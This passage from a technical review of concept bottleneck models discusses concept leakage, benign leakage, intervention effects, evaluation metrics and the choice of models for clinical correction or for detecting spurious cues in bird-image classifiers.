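In the second test, replacing all the predicted concepts with the true ones raised the accuracy of every model except the label-free CBM, whose accuracy dropped sharply.

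Modelling dependence therefore does not have to cause leakage, but these results come from a design that passes each concept to the label predictor as 0 or 1. The paper also adds latent classes to a CEM, which raised the CEM's average accuracy under corrections on CUB from 87.5% to 99.3%, but the leakage tests did not cover this version. Latent classes change only the CEM's probabilities, so its vectors can still carry extra information from the image.

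### Evidence about a bird and changes to a bird

An intervention on a concept can have two uses. An expert who reports that a bird has black wings is supplying evidence about its other features, such as the tail, so the correction should spread to those concepts. Someone who asks what the model would predict if only the wings were black wants the other concepts to stay the same. The requirement that correcting "black wings" should not change anything else applies only to this second use. A latent class CBM spreads corrections by default, so an interface for the second use has to hold the other concepts fixed.

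Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) make a similar distinction in *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, which gives a causal account of what it means for a learned value to match a human concept. They call a learned value aligned with a concept if it meets two conditions. Fixing the concept must fix the value, apart from random noise, even if other concepts change. The value must also move in a consistent direction as the concept changes, so that a person can interpret it.

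Under this definition, concepts may depend on each other. Among the 100 birds, black wings and black tails have a correlation of 0.6. An encoder that responds only to the wings is aligned, even though its value for "black wings" is correlated with the tail, because painting the tail would not change that value. An encoder that infers black wings from the tail is not aligned, because painting the tail would change its value while the wings stayed the same.

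One concept can even cause another. Flamingos get their colour from their food, so a change of diet eventually changes the feathers, and an aligned value for "pink feathers" should change with them.

Under this account, a correlation between two learned values is not evidence of a fault. To find out whether a value is aligned, an evaluator has to change one concept and keep the others fixed, as in the tests with masked or edited photographs. Leakage scores cannot show whether a value is aligned, because they use only unaltered images.

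### Squeezing extra information out of the concept values

If the values contain extra information, a designer can try to remove it during training. One approach is to separate the representations of different concepts geometrically. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) does this for concept directions in ordinary image networks, using a penalty that pushes the directions towards right angles. Adding or removing one concept then disturbed correlated concepts less. But values along directions at right angles can still be correlated, so the penalty does not limit what information each value contains.

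Minimal CBMs, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* introduced, limit the contents directly. An ordinary CBM rewards a value for containing everything about its concept but does not penalise it for containing more. In the extreme case, the value could encode the entire image and still predict the concept perfectly. The minimal CBM therefore adds a penalty on

I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ)

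This is the information that the value Zⱼ contains about the image X beyond what the true label Cⱼ provides. In practice, the encoder adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each value, and the penalty is proportional to the squared distance between the value before the noise and a fixed target. The target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. If two birds with black wings have different values before the noise, at least one of those values is not 3, which increases the penalty.

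The fixed targets also make corrections simpler, because an expert's answer becomes 3 or −3 and nobody has to choose a percentile of the training scores.

The noise and the penalty reduce leakage but do not rule it out. Suppose half of the black-winged species have values of 2.8 and the other half 3.2. The noise hides most of that difference, leaving about 0.03 bits of extra information about the species. But if each of the 112 concepts leaked that much about a different division of the species, together they could provide about 3 of the 7.6 bits needed to identify one. Training also rewards correct species predictions, so it may produce small leaks like these despite the penalty.

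Alshami and colleagues' results fit this concern, because the minimal CBM was among the soft models whose accuracy far exceeded what the true PartImageNet concepts allow. A heavier penalty might have reduced the leak, but it would probably also have lowered task accuracy.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a broader penalty that limits all the information the concept values contain about the image. It relies on the rest of the training to preserve what the concepts and the answer need. Judging by the impurity scores reported earlier, IntCEM benefited most clearly, while the hard, independently trained CBM had little to remove and hardly changed.

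Removing leaked information can have little effect on accuracy. Moreau and colleagues' penalty on concepts-task leakage (CTL), for example, lowered accuracy on news articles by 0.2 percentage points. Accuracy falls much more when the concepts do not determine the answer.

### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this is the normal situation, because nobody can list and label every relevant concept in advance. If a dataset of animals has no label for scales, a model without leakage may be unable to recognise reptiles. He therefore proposes controlling leakage rather than eliminating it.

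He calls leakage benign when each concept's representation has two parts. One part represents the concept and is the part that an intervention changes. The other part, the residual, contains additional information. Two conditions must hold:

- *Sufficiency*: the residuals contain all the information about the answer that is in the image but not in the true concepts, I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).
- *Localization*: the information that a concept adds about the answer is in the part that an intervention changes.

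Suppose there are four equally common species, two of which have black wings, and "black wings" is the only concept. Knowing whether the wings are black leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the species. A residual is sufficient if it supplies that bit. Localization rules out a residual that also reveals whether the wings are black, because the concept would then add nothing and the label predictor could ignore an expert's correction.

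To encourage both, he adds a term to the training loss:

total loss = usual loss + λ_int · L_task(prediction with all true concepts, *y*)

The added term is the error that remains after an expert has corrected every concept. Its lowest possible value is H(Y | C, R), the uncertainty about the answer given the true concepts C and the residuals R. This equals H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C). Since H(Y | C) depends only on the data, the model can lower this minimum only by putting more information into the residuals about the answer that the concepts don't provide. In the example with four species, the term falls from 1 bit to 0 as the residual comes to separate the two species within each wing colour.

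The proof covers only sufficiency and assumes that interventions already change the right part. He hypothesizes that localization arises because the true value of each concept appears in a fixed place during training, and using it there is simpler than storing another copy elsewhere. Neural networks tend to find the simpler solution.

### What the added term achieved

The main experiments compare the hybrid CBM mentioned earlier, which has 22 of the 112 CUB concepts and 500 unlabelled units, with an independently trained CBM that has the same 22 concepts and little leakage.

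| Measure | Hybrid CBM with the added term | Independent CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Average ROC AUC of the concepts | 0.937 | 0.939 |

The hybrid CBM was far more accurate, with equally good concept predictions. It also responded well to corrections, unlike a hybrid CBM trained without the added term. The term had a similar effect on CEMs trained without random corrections.

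Parisini and colleagues provide independent evidence of how well leakage can replace missing concepts. When they removed up to 90% of the CUB concepts, the task accuracy of CEMs stayed essentially the same. They see this as a sign that CEMs depend on leakage, while Espinosa Zarlenga would see it as a reason to use CEMs.

On the same 22 concepts, the added term improved the response to corrections in all six designs he tried. These included soft and logit CBMs, in which a correction replaces the only number representing a concept and erases any other information it held. Losing that information did more harm on a dataset of animals, where the models used only 9 of the 85 concepts. Soft CBMs trained with the term were more accurate there than the independent CBM before any corrections, but their accuracy fell as he corrected the concepts.

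In another experiment, he chose 22 units in an ordinary network and trained the network with the added term, but never required the units to predict the concepts. The network still responded well to corrections, although its units predicted the matching concepts with an average ROC AUC of 0.81, well below the 0.94 of the models above. He presents this as evidence that the term encourages localization. It also means that a network can respond well to corrections even when the values a person reads before making them are much less reliable.

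### Explanations that leave out part of the reasoning

The main objection to benign leakage is that it hides part of the model's reasoning from users. If 500 unlabelled units also influence the prediction, the list of 22 concepts does not fully explain it.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that "interpretable" has no agreed, measurable definition, so he tests the hybrid CBM on the measures that other researchers use. Besides concept accuracy and response to corrections, he compares the label predictors' weights. For each species, he lists the five inputs with the largest weights in the hybrid CBM and does the same for the independent CBM. The two lists share 4.31 inputs on average. Two independent CBMs trained from different random seeds share 4.45, and a hybrid CBM without the added term shares only 2.01 with an independent one. He concludes that the hybrid CBM uses its concepts in much the same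 way as a model without leakage.

The weights show only that the named concepts have similar importance relative to each other, not how much the unlabelled units contribute. Five hundred small weights can together have more effect than five large ones. Each contribution also depends on the value the weight multiplies, and the concept values lie between 0 and 1, while those of the unlabelled units are not limited to that range.

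The hybrid CBM is 26 percentage points more accurate than the independent CBM, so it must be right where the independent CBM is wrong on at least 26% of the test photographs. This suggests that the unnamed units matter a great deal. If the five most important concepts look almost the same in both models, listing them cannot explain why the predictions differ. Debot and Marra's sidechannel independence score would directly measure how much the predictions depend on the unnamed units.

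He accepts that such explanations are partial, but argues that incomplete concepts make explanations partial for every model, with or without leakage. This is true of explanations of the bird, since 22 concepts cannot capture everything that distinguishes a crow from a raven. But the independent CBM's prediction can be explained completely, even when it is wrong, because it depends only on the model's weights and 22 values that a person can read.

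The kind of explanation needed depends on the purpose. A birdwatcher who wants the right species and some supporting reasons is better off with the hybrid CBM. An auditor who has to establish that a model does not use a patient's ethnicity must account for everything that affects the prediction, including unnamed units, since these could encode ethnicity. Espinosa Zarlenga considers such shortcuts a legitimate concern, but one that applies to neural networks in general, and does not try to address it.

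Interpretability also depends on where the model stores the extra information. A hybrid CBM stores it in separate units, so a designer can report how much of each score came from named concepts and how much from everything else. A CEM stores it inside the vector labelled "black wings", so a person who sees a large contribution from that vector will reasonably attribute it to the wings. The leak is easy to see only in the hybrid CBM, even though both models might satisfy the definition of benign leakage.

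Accuracy gained through leakage may also be fragile. In Skirzyński and colleagues' experiment with fictional robots, models that passed on extra information did no better than an ordinary network on robots with unfamiliar feet. The hybrid CBM's 26-point advantage was measured on test photographs of the same 200 species as the training data.

### What the human studies measured

Whether concept dependence makes a model harder to understand depends partly on how people interpret it. Espinosa Zarlenga cites user studies by Papenmeier and colleagues (2019) and Nussberger and colleagues (2022) to support his premise that people are unwilling to give up accuracy for interpretability. Those studies are about that choice, not about whether leaked or correlated concepts mislead people.

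Neither of the user studies of CBMs described earlier varied the dependence between concepts while keeping the rest of the model the same. Panousis and Marcos found that people's trust followed the correctness of the listed concepts more closely than it followed the model's accuracy, which is in tension with the premise that accuracy comes first. Alshami and colleagues asked whether the images that activate a concept have a single meaning.

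A direct test could use two models with equal accuracy, one of which leaks. Participants would see the concept values for a photograph and try to predict the model's answer, then try again after one concept changes. If leakage makes a model harder to understand, their predictions should be worse for the leaking model. The same method could test correlated concepts by checking whether people expect correcting a wing concept to change a tail concept.

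## Reading the measures together

A CBM can do well on one measure of concept quality and badly on another. An evaluator can resolve many of these conflicts by knowing what each measure misses and calculating the scores in a sensible order.

### An order for the evaluation

Cheap checks should come first, because their results affect how to read the expensive ones:

1. Train linear and flexible predictors on the true concepts to get the reference accuracy. Measure the dependence between the true concepts, and compare a sample of labels with the images.
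2. Train the model several times, together with a hard CBM on the same concepts and a black-box model (an ordinary network without concepts).
3. Compare the task accuracies with the reference accuracy, and look at each concept's accuracy separately.
4. Give the model its own rounded concept predictions as corrections, and then the true values.
5. Cover or edit parts of the images to see whether each concept responds to its own evidence.
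6. Estimate leakage for each concept as well as on average.
7. Count the concepts behind each prediction.

Parisini and colleagues also start with the reference accuracy. If a soft model's accuracy is clearly higher, the later leakage scores only help to locate the leak.

| Measure | Needs | Cost | A bad score suggests | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference accuracy | Concept and task labels | Minutes | Missing concepts or an inflexible label predictor | Faults in the trained model |
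| Concept accuracy | Concept labels | One run | A badly learned concept or bad labels | Leakage, wrong evidence |
| True corrections | Concept and task labels | One run of the label predictor per step | Leakage or bad substitute values | Leaks the prediction can do without |
| Own answers as corrections | Task labels | One extra run | Reliance on something other than the rounded concepts | Wrong evidence |
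| Masked or edited images | Part outlines or an image generator | Making and checking the images | Response to the wrong evidence | Leaks from the right part |
| Energy pointing game (EPG) | Part outlines | One map per image and concept | Wrong evidence or a coarse map | Leaks from the right part |
| CTL and ICL | Concept and task labels | 112 and 6,216 comparisons on CUB | Extra information about the task or other concepts | Information split between concepts or sent around them |
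| OIS | Concept labels | Over 12,000 small networks per matrix on CUB | Extra or missing information about concepts | Leakage about the task alone |
| NIS | Concept labels | One small network | Unclear, since leakage can lower it | Many leaks |
| Contribution counts, deletion curves | Task labels for the curves | Repeated runs of the label predictor | Too many concepts to check | False or misnamed concepts |
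| Coherence, visual polysemanticity | A second image network | Minutes to hours | A concept with mixed evidence | Consistently wrong evidence |

The running time of the last two measures is hard to predict. When Alshami and colleagues timed them on 2,405 images with one graphics processor, visual polysemanticity took 35 to 52 minutes per model. Coherence took 8 minutes for one model and almost 8 hours for another.

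### Repeated runs

Scores vary because retraining from a different random seed produces a different model, and because some measures give a different number each time they are applied to the same model. Parisini and colleagues trained each kind of model five times and calculated each score five times per model. An evaluator who does this should average the five estimates for each model, then calculate the uncertainty from the five averages. Treating all 25 numbers as independent would understate the uncertainty.

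Alshami and colleagues used three seeds, which is enough for some scores but not others. For most of their models, the detection rate for inserted bird attributes had a standard deviation of 1 to 2 percentage points. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, three runs give a 95% margin of error of about 4 points. For the minimal CBM, the standard deviation was 18 points, so the margin is about 45 points with three runs and 13 with ten. Five seeds are a reasonable minimum, or ten if the runs disagree or two models have close scores. Skirzyński and colleagues used ten and compared models seed by seed.

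Models with nearly the same accuracy can also rely on different concepts. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* trained ten ordinary CBMs from different seeds and listed the ten most important concepts in each model that performed about as well as the best. The combined list had 51 concepts on CUB and 43 on a dataset of animals, compared with the ten it would have had if the models had all relied on the same concepts. An explanation from one run may therefore not hold for another. The researchers recommend fixing the model selection criteria in advance, because otherwise people can pick the model that looks best.

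### A hard CBM and a black-box model as reference points

A hard CBM should have almost no leakage, so its score on a leakage measure shows how much of that measure comes from noise or bias. If OIS is 0.10 for a hard CBM and 0.12 for a soft one, the soft model's score is little evidence of leakage.

The black-box model shows how much accuracy the images allow. On PartImageNet, the soft models came within 6 points of the black-box model, even though their concepts could account for only a small part of that accuracy.

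A CBM can be more accurate than the black-box model. On Skirzyński and colleagues' fictional robots, a CBM with the right concepts was over 4 percentage points more accurate than the black-box model once a person had corrected its concepts.

### A model with clean concepts that it doesn't use

Skirzyński and colleagues also tested an energy-based CBM (ECBM), which uses one encoding of the image both to detect the concepts and to predict the answer. It predicts the answer from the image until someone corrects a concept, then predicts from the concepts instead.

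The table shows results for models whose concept list lacked the general foot-shape concept. The last column gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the researchers supplied each model's own concept predictions as corrections:

| Model | CTL | ICL | Change with its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 |
| CEM | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 |
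| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 |

The ECBM has the lowest leakage scores because its concept values contain almost no extra information. But these scores don't measure whether the prediction uses those values.

Supplying the ECBM's own rounded answers as corrections switches no concept between present and absent, but the model still lost 6.0 points on the robots selected for correction. With concept labels from a vision-language model, it lost 44.5 points when given its own rounded answers and 43.2 when given the true ones, so wrong concept predictions cannot explain the drop.

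The drop alone does not show whether the missing information was encoded in the concept values or bypassed them. The near-zero CTL means the values contain little extra information, so most of the missing information must have bypassed them.

The ordinary CBM has the opposite pattern. Its concept probabilities contain some extra information, but its accuracy didn't change, probably because its label predictor received values that were already rounded. CTL measures the information available in the values it is given, whether or not the label predictor uses it. The leakage scores in this comparison come from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little.

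### Two reference accuracies for the same birds

Scores can also conflict because they use different labels. On CUB, the majority-vote labels give a reference accuracy of 100%. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) instead trained predictors on the labels annotators gave each photograph, and the best one identified 37.5% of the species.

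Hard CBMs reach 72% or 73% accuracy on CUB with almost no CTL, so they show no sign of extra information when measured against the majority-vote labels. Yet their accuracy is almost twice what the concepts annotators recorded for each bird would allow. Both results are possible because an encoder can recognise the species and then output its standard list of concepts. CTL cannot detect this when it uses the same list as its baseline.

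Saralajew and colleagues looked for the source of the information by restricting the image network so that each feature depended on only a small patch of the photograph. A classifier trained to predict the species from the resulting concept scores was 43% accurate, compared with 72% for an unrestricted network. Much of the information about the species therefore came from features that depended on more than a small patch.

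Some of that information may be legitimate, since a patch cannot show a bird's size or overall shape. The 37.5% is not a strict limit either, because only one person labelled each photograph and the labels contain mistakes. But the comparison shows that zero CTL on CUB is weak evidence that concepts reflect what is visible.

### Intervention risk

Alshami and colleagues combine three scores into one estimate of how risky it is to correct a model's concepts:

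intervention risk = CTL + (1 − EPG) + (1 − purity)

EPG stands for grounding, and lower risk is better. Suppose two models predict a yes/no diagnosis:

| Model | CTL | EPG | Purity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.00 + 0.80 + 0.40 = 1.20 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.60 = 1.20 |

Models A and B have equal risks but different faults. If the two diagnoses are equally common, each of model B's concept values carries on average 0.4 bits more information about the diagnosis than its label does. A doctor who corrects a concept may erase this extra information. Model A doesn't leak, but most of the evidence for its concepts lies outside the relevant part of the image.

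Counting CTL twice raises model B's risk to 1.60 and leaves model A's at 1.20. Counting grounding twice gives 2.00 for A and 1.40 for B, which reverses the ranking. Alshami and colleagues allow different weights for different uses, as long as the evaluator sets them in advance. They still report each score separately.

Changing the weights would not fix every problem with the formula. Leakage can count twice because it also tends to lower purity. On Pascal-Part, Grad-CAM gave every model an EPG of 0.06 or 0.07, so the grounding term hardly affects the comparison. A model like the ECBM gets a low CTL term even though its predictions do not depend on its concepts. The formula also does not measure the effect of correcting concepts, so an evaluator should check the score against an intervention curve.

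The soft models generally had higher task accuracy and higher risk than the hard ones, but the size of this trade-off depends on the dataset. The hard models were over 60 points less accurate than the soft ones on PartImageNet, where the concepts are far from complete, but about as accurate on CUB.

Alshami and colleagues also report correlations between the metrics. Within each dataset, they analyse hard and soft models separately, so each correlation uses only three models. With three points, two unrelated scores have a correlation beyond ±0.9 about 29% of the time.

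Deletion curves have been described as agreeing with purity and leakage, because hard models lose accuracy faster when concepts are removed. Hard models do lose accuracy faster on CUB, where the three of them have the smallest areas under the deletion curve. On Pascal-Part, however, an ordinary soft CBM has the smallest area (0.111), and one of the hard models has the second largest (0.191).

Measures of the same property may not agree either. On CUB, the rank correlation between EPG (averaged over three attribution methods) and the detection rate for inserted attributes is 0.37, based on published averages for six models. With so few models, this is consistent with no relationship, so one grounding measure cannot replace the other.

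### Choosing a model that doctors will correct

Suppose a clinic wants a model that detects melanoma and lets doctors correct its concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues compared two candidates on Derm7pt, a dataset of skin images with seven concepts annotated by clinicians. One model learned from the clinicians' labels, and the other from labels made by CLIP:

| Concepts corrected | Clinicians' labels | CLIP's labels |
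|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 69.7% |
| Up to 1 | 72.5% | 62.4% |
| Up to 2 | 73.6% | 60.0% |
| Up to 5 | 83.8% | 60.2% |
| All | 83.8% | 68.8% |

The clinic should choose the model trained on the clinicians' labels. The model with CLIP's labels looks slightly better before any corrections, and it loses only 0.9 points after all of them. But doctors rarely have time to check everything, and when they correct up to two concepts, the model with CLIP's labels loses 9.7 points.

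Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) call this problem partial intervention harm in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*. They measure it as the average task loss after correcting some concepts minus the average loss before, so a positive value means harm. They also prove that the two conditions for benign leakage do not prevent harm, even when one holds exactly and the other almost exactly.

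Partial corrections can do harm even without leakage, because two mistakes can cancel out. Suppose a model predicts melanoma when a lesion has streaks but no regular pigment network. It wrongly detects both features in a harmless lesion, so it correctly predicts no melanoma, but only by luck. If a doctor corrects only the pigment network, the prediction changes to melanoma, and correcting the streaks as well changes it back.

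Training a model to be accurate after every concept has been corrected reduced the harm from correcting all the concepts, but did not reliably prevent harm when only some were corrected. Verghese and colleagues added a penalty for corrections that increase the loss. Combining the two methods made harm from partial corrections much rarer and smaller while preserving accuracy. With seven concepts there are only 128 possible sets of corrections, so the clinic can test them all.

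The clinic should use doctors' real answers for this test. On the robots, Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert with a language model, and each identified about 80% of the concepts correctly. The expert's corrections produced 42% of the gain that perfect corrections would, but the language model's produced only 11%. The language model's answers were guesses for the robots' knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. The clinic therefore needs to measure doctors' accuracy on each concept separately.

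A model can also have high overall accuracy while failing to detect a rare disease. In a version of the robot task where 87.5% of robots were of one type, a probabilistic CBM always predicted that type. One perfect correction left its accuracy at 87.5% but raised an ordinary CBM's accuracy from 83.9% to 95.2%. The clinic should report how many melanomas the model finds before and after corrections.

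CTL is most useful here for individual concepts. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. If the model's value for tumour grade also encodes whether the cancer has spread, a doctor who corrects the grade may erase that information. A high CTL for tumour grade would be a warning of this risk before anyone corrects the grade.

### Choosing a model to find spurious cues

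Suppose a researcher wants to know whether models trained on bird photographs rely on the wrong evidence. Nobody will correct the concepts, so partial intervention harm doesn't matter. An intervention curve could even be misleading, because it can rise even when the model predicts "black wings" from the bird's head.

The researcher needs to trace each concept to a place in the image. Saralajew and colleagues' patch-based model allows this because each concept score depends on a single patch of known size. With majority-vote labels, the patches showed that the model often relied on a spurious cue, using the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail.

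A CEM would be a poor choice for this purpose. Its concept scores barely changed when the researchers covered the relevant body part, so they showed little about what the model was using. A classifier also could not reconstruct the CEM's predictions from its concept scores, because some of the information was in its vectors. The patch-based model is the better choice, even though its concept scores identify fewer species than those of an unrestricted network. Before concluding that another model has the same fault, the researcher should cover or edit the heads in that model's test images.

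Using several training runs is especially important in this search. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* shows five models for the class "beaver", one of which relied on the spurious concept "jungle". If one model in five relies on a cue, a single run has an 80% chance of missing it, and ten runs have about an 11% chance of all missing it.

A fixed list of concepts can also miss a cue that nobody thought to name, such as a shaded background. Discovered concepts can help reveal such cues. Coherence and visual polysemanticity scores can then indicate which discovered concepts are consistent enough to inspect first.
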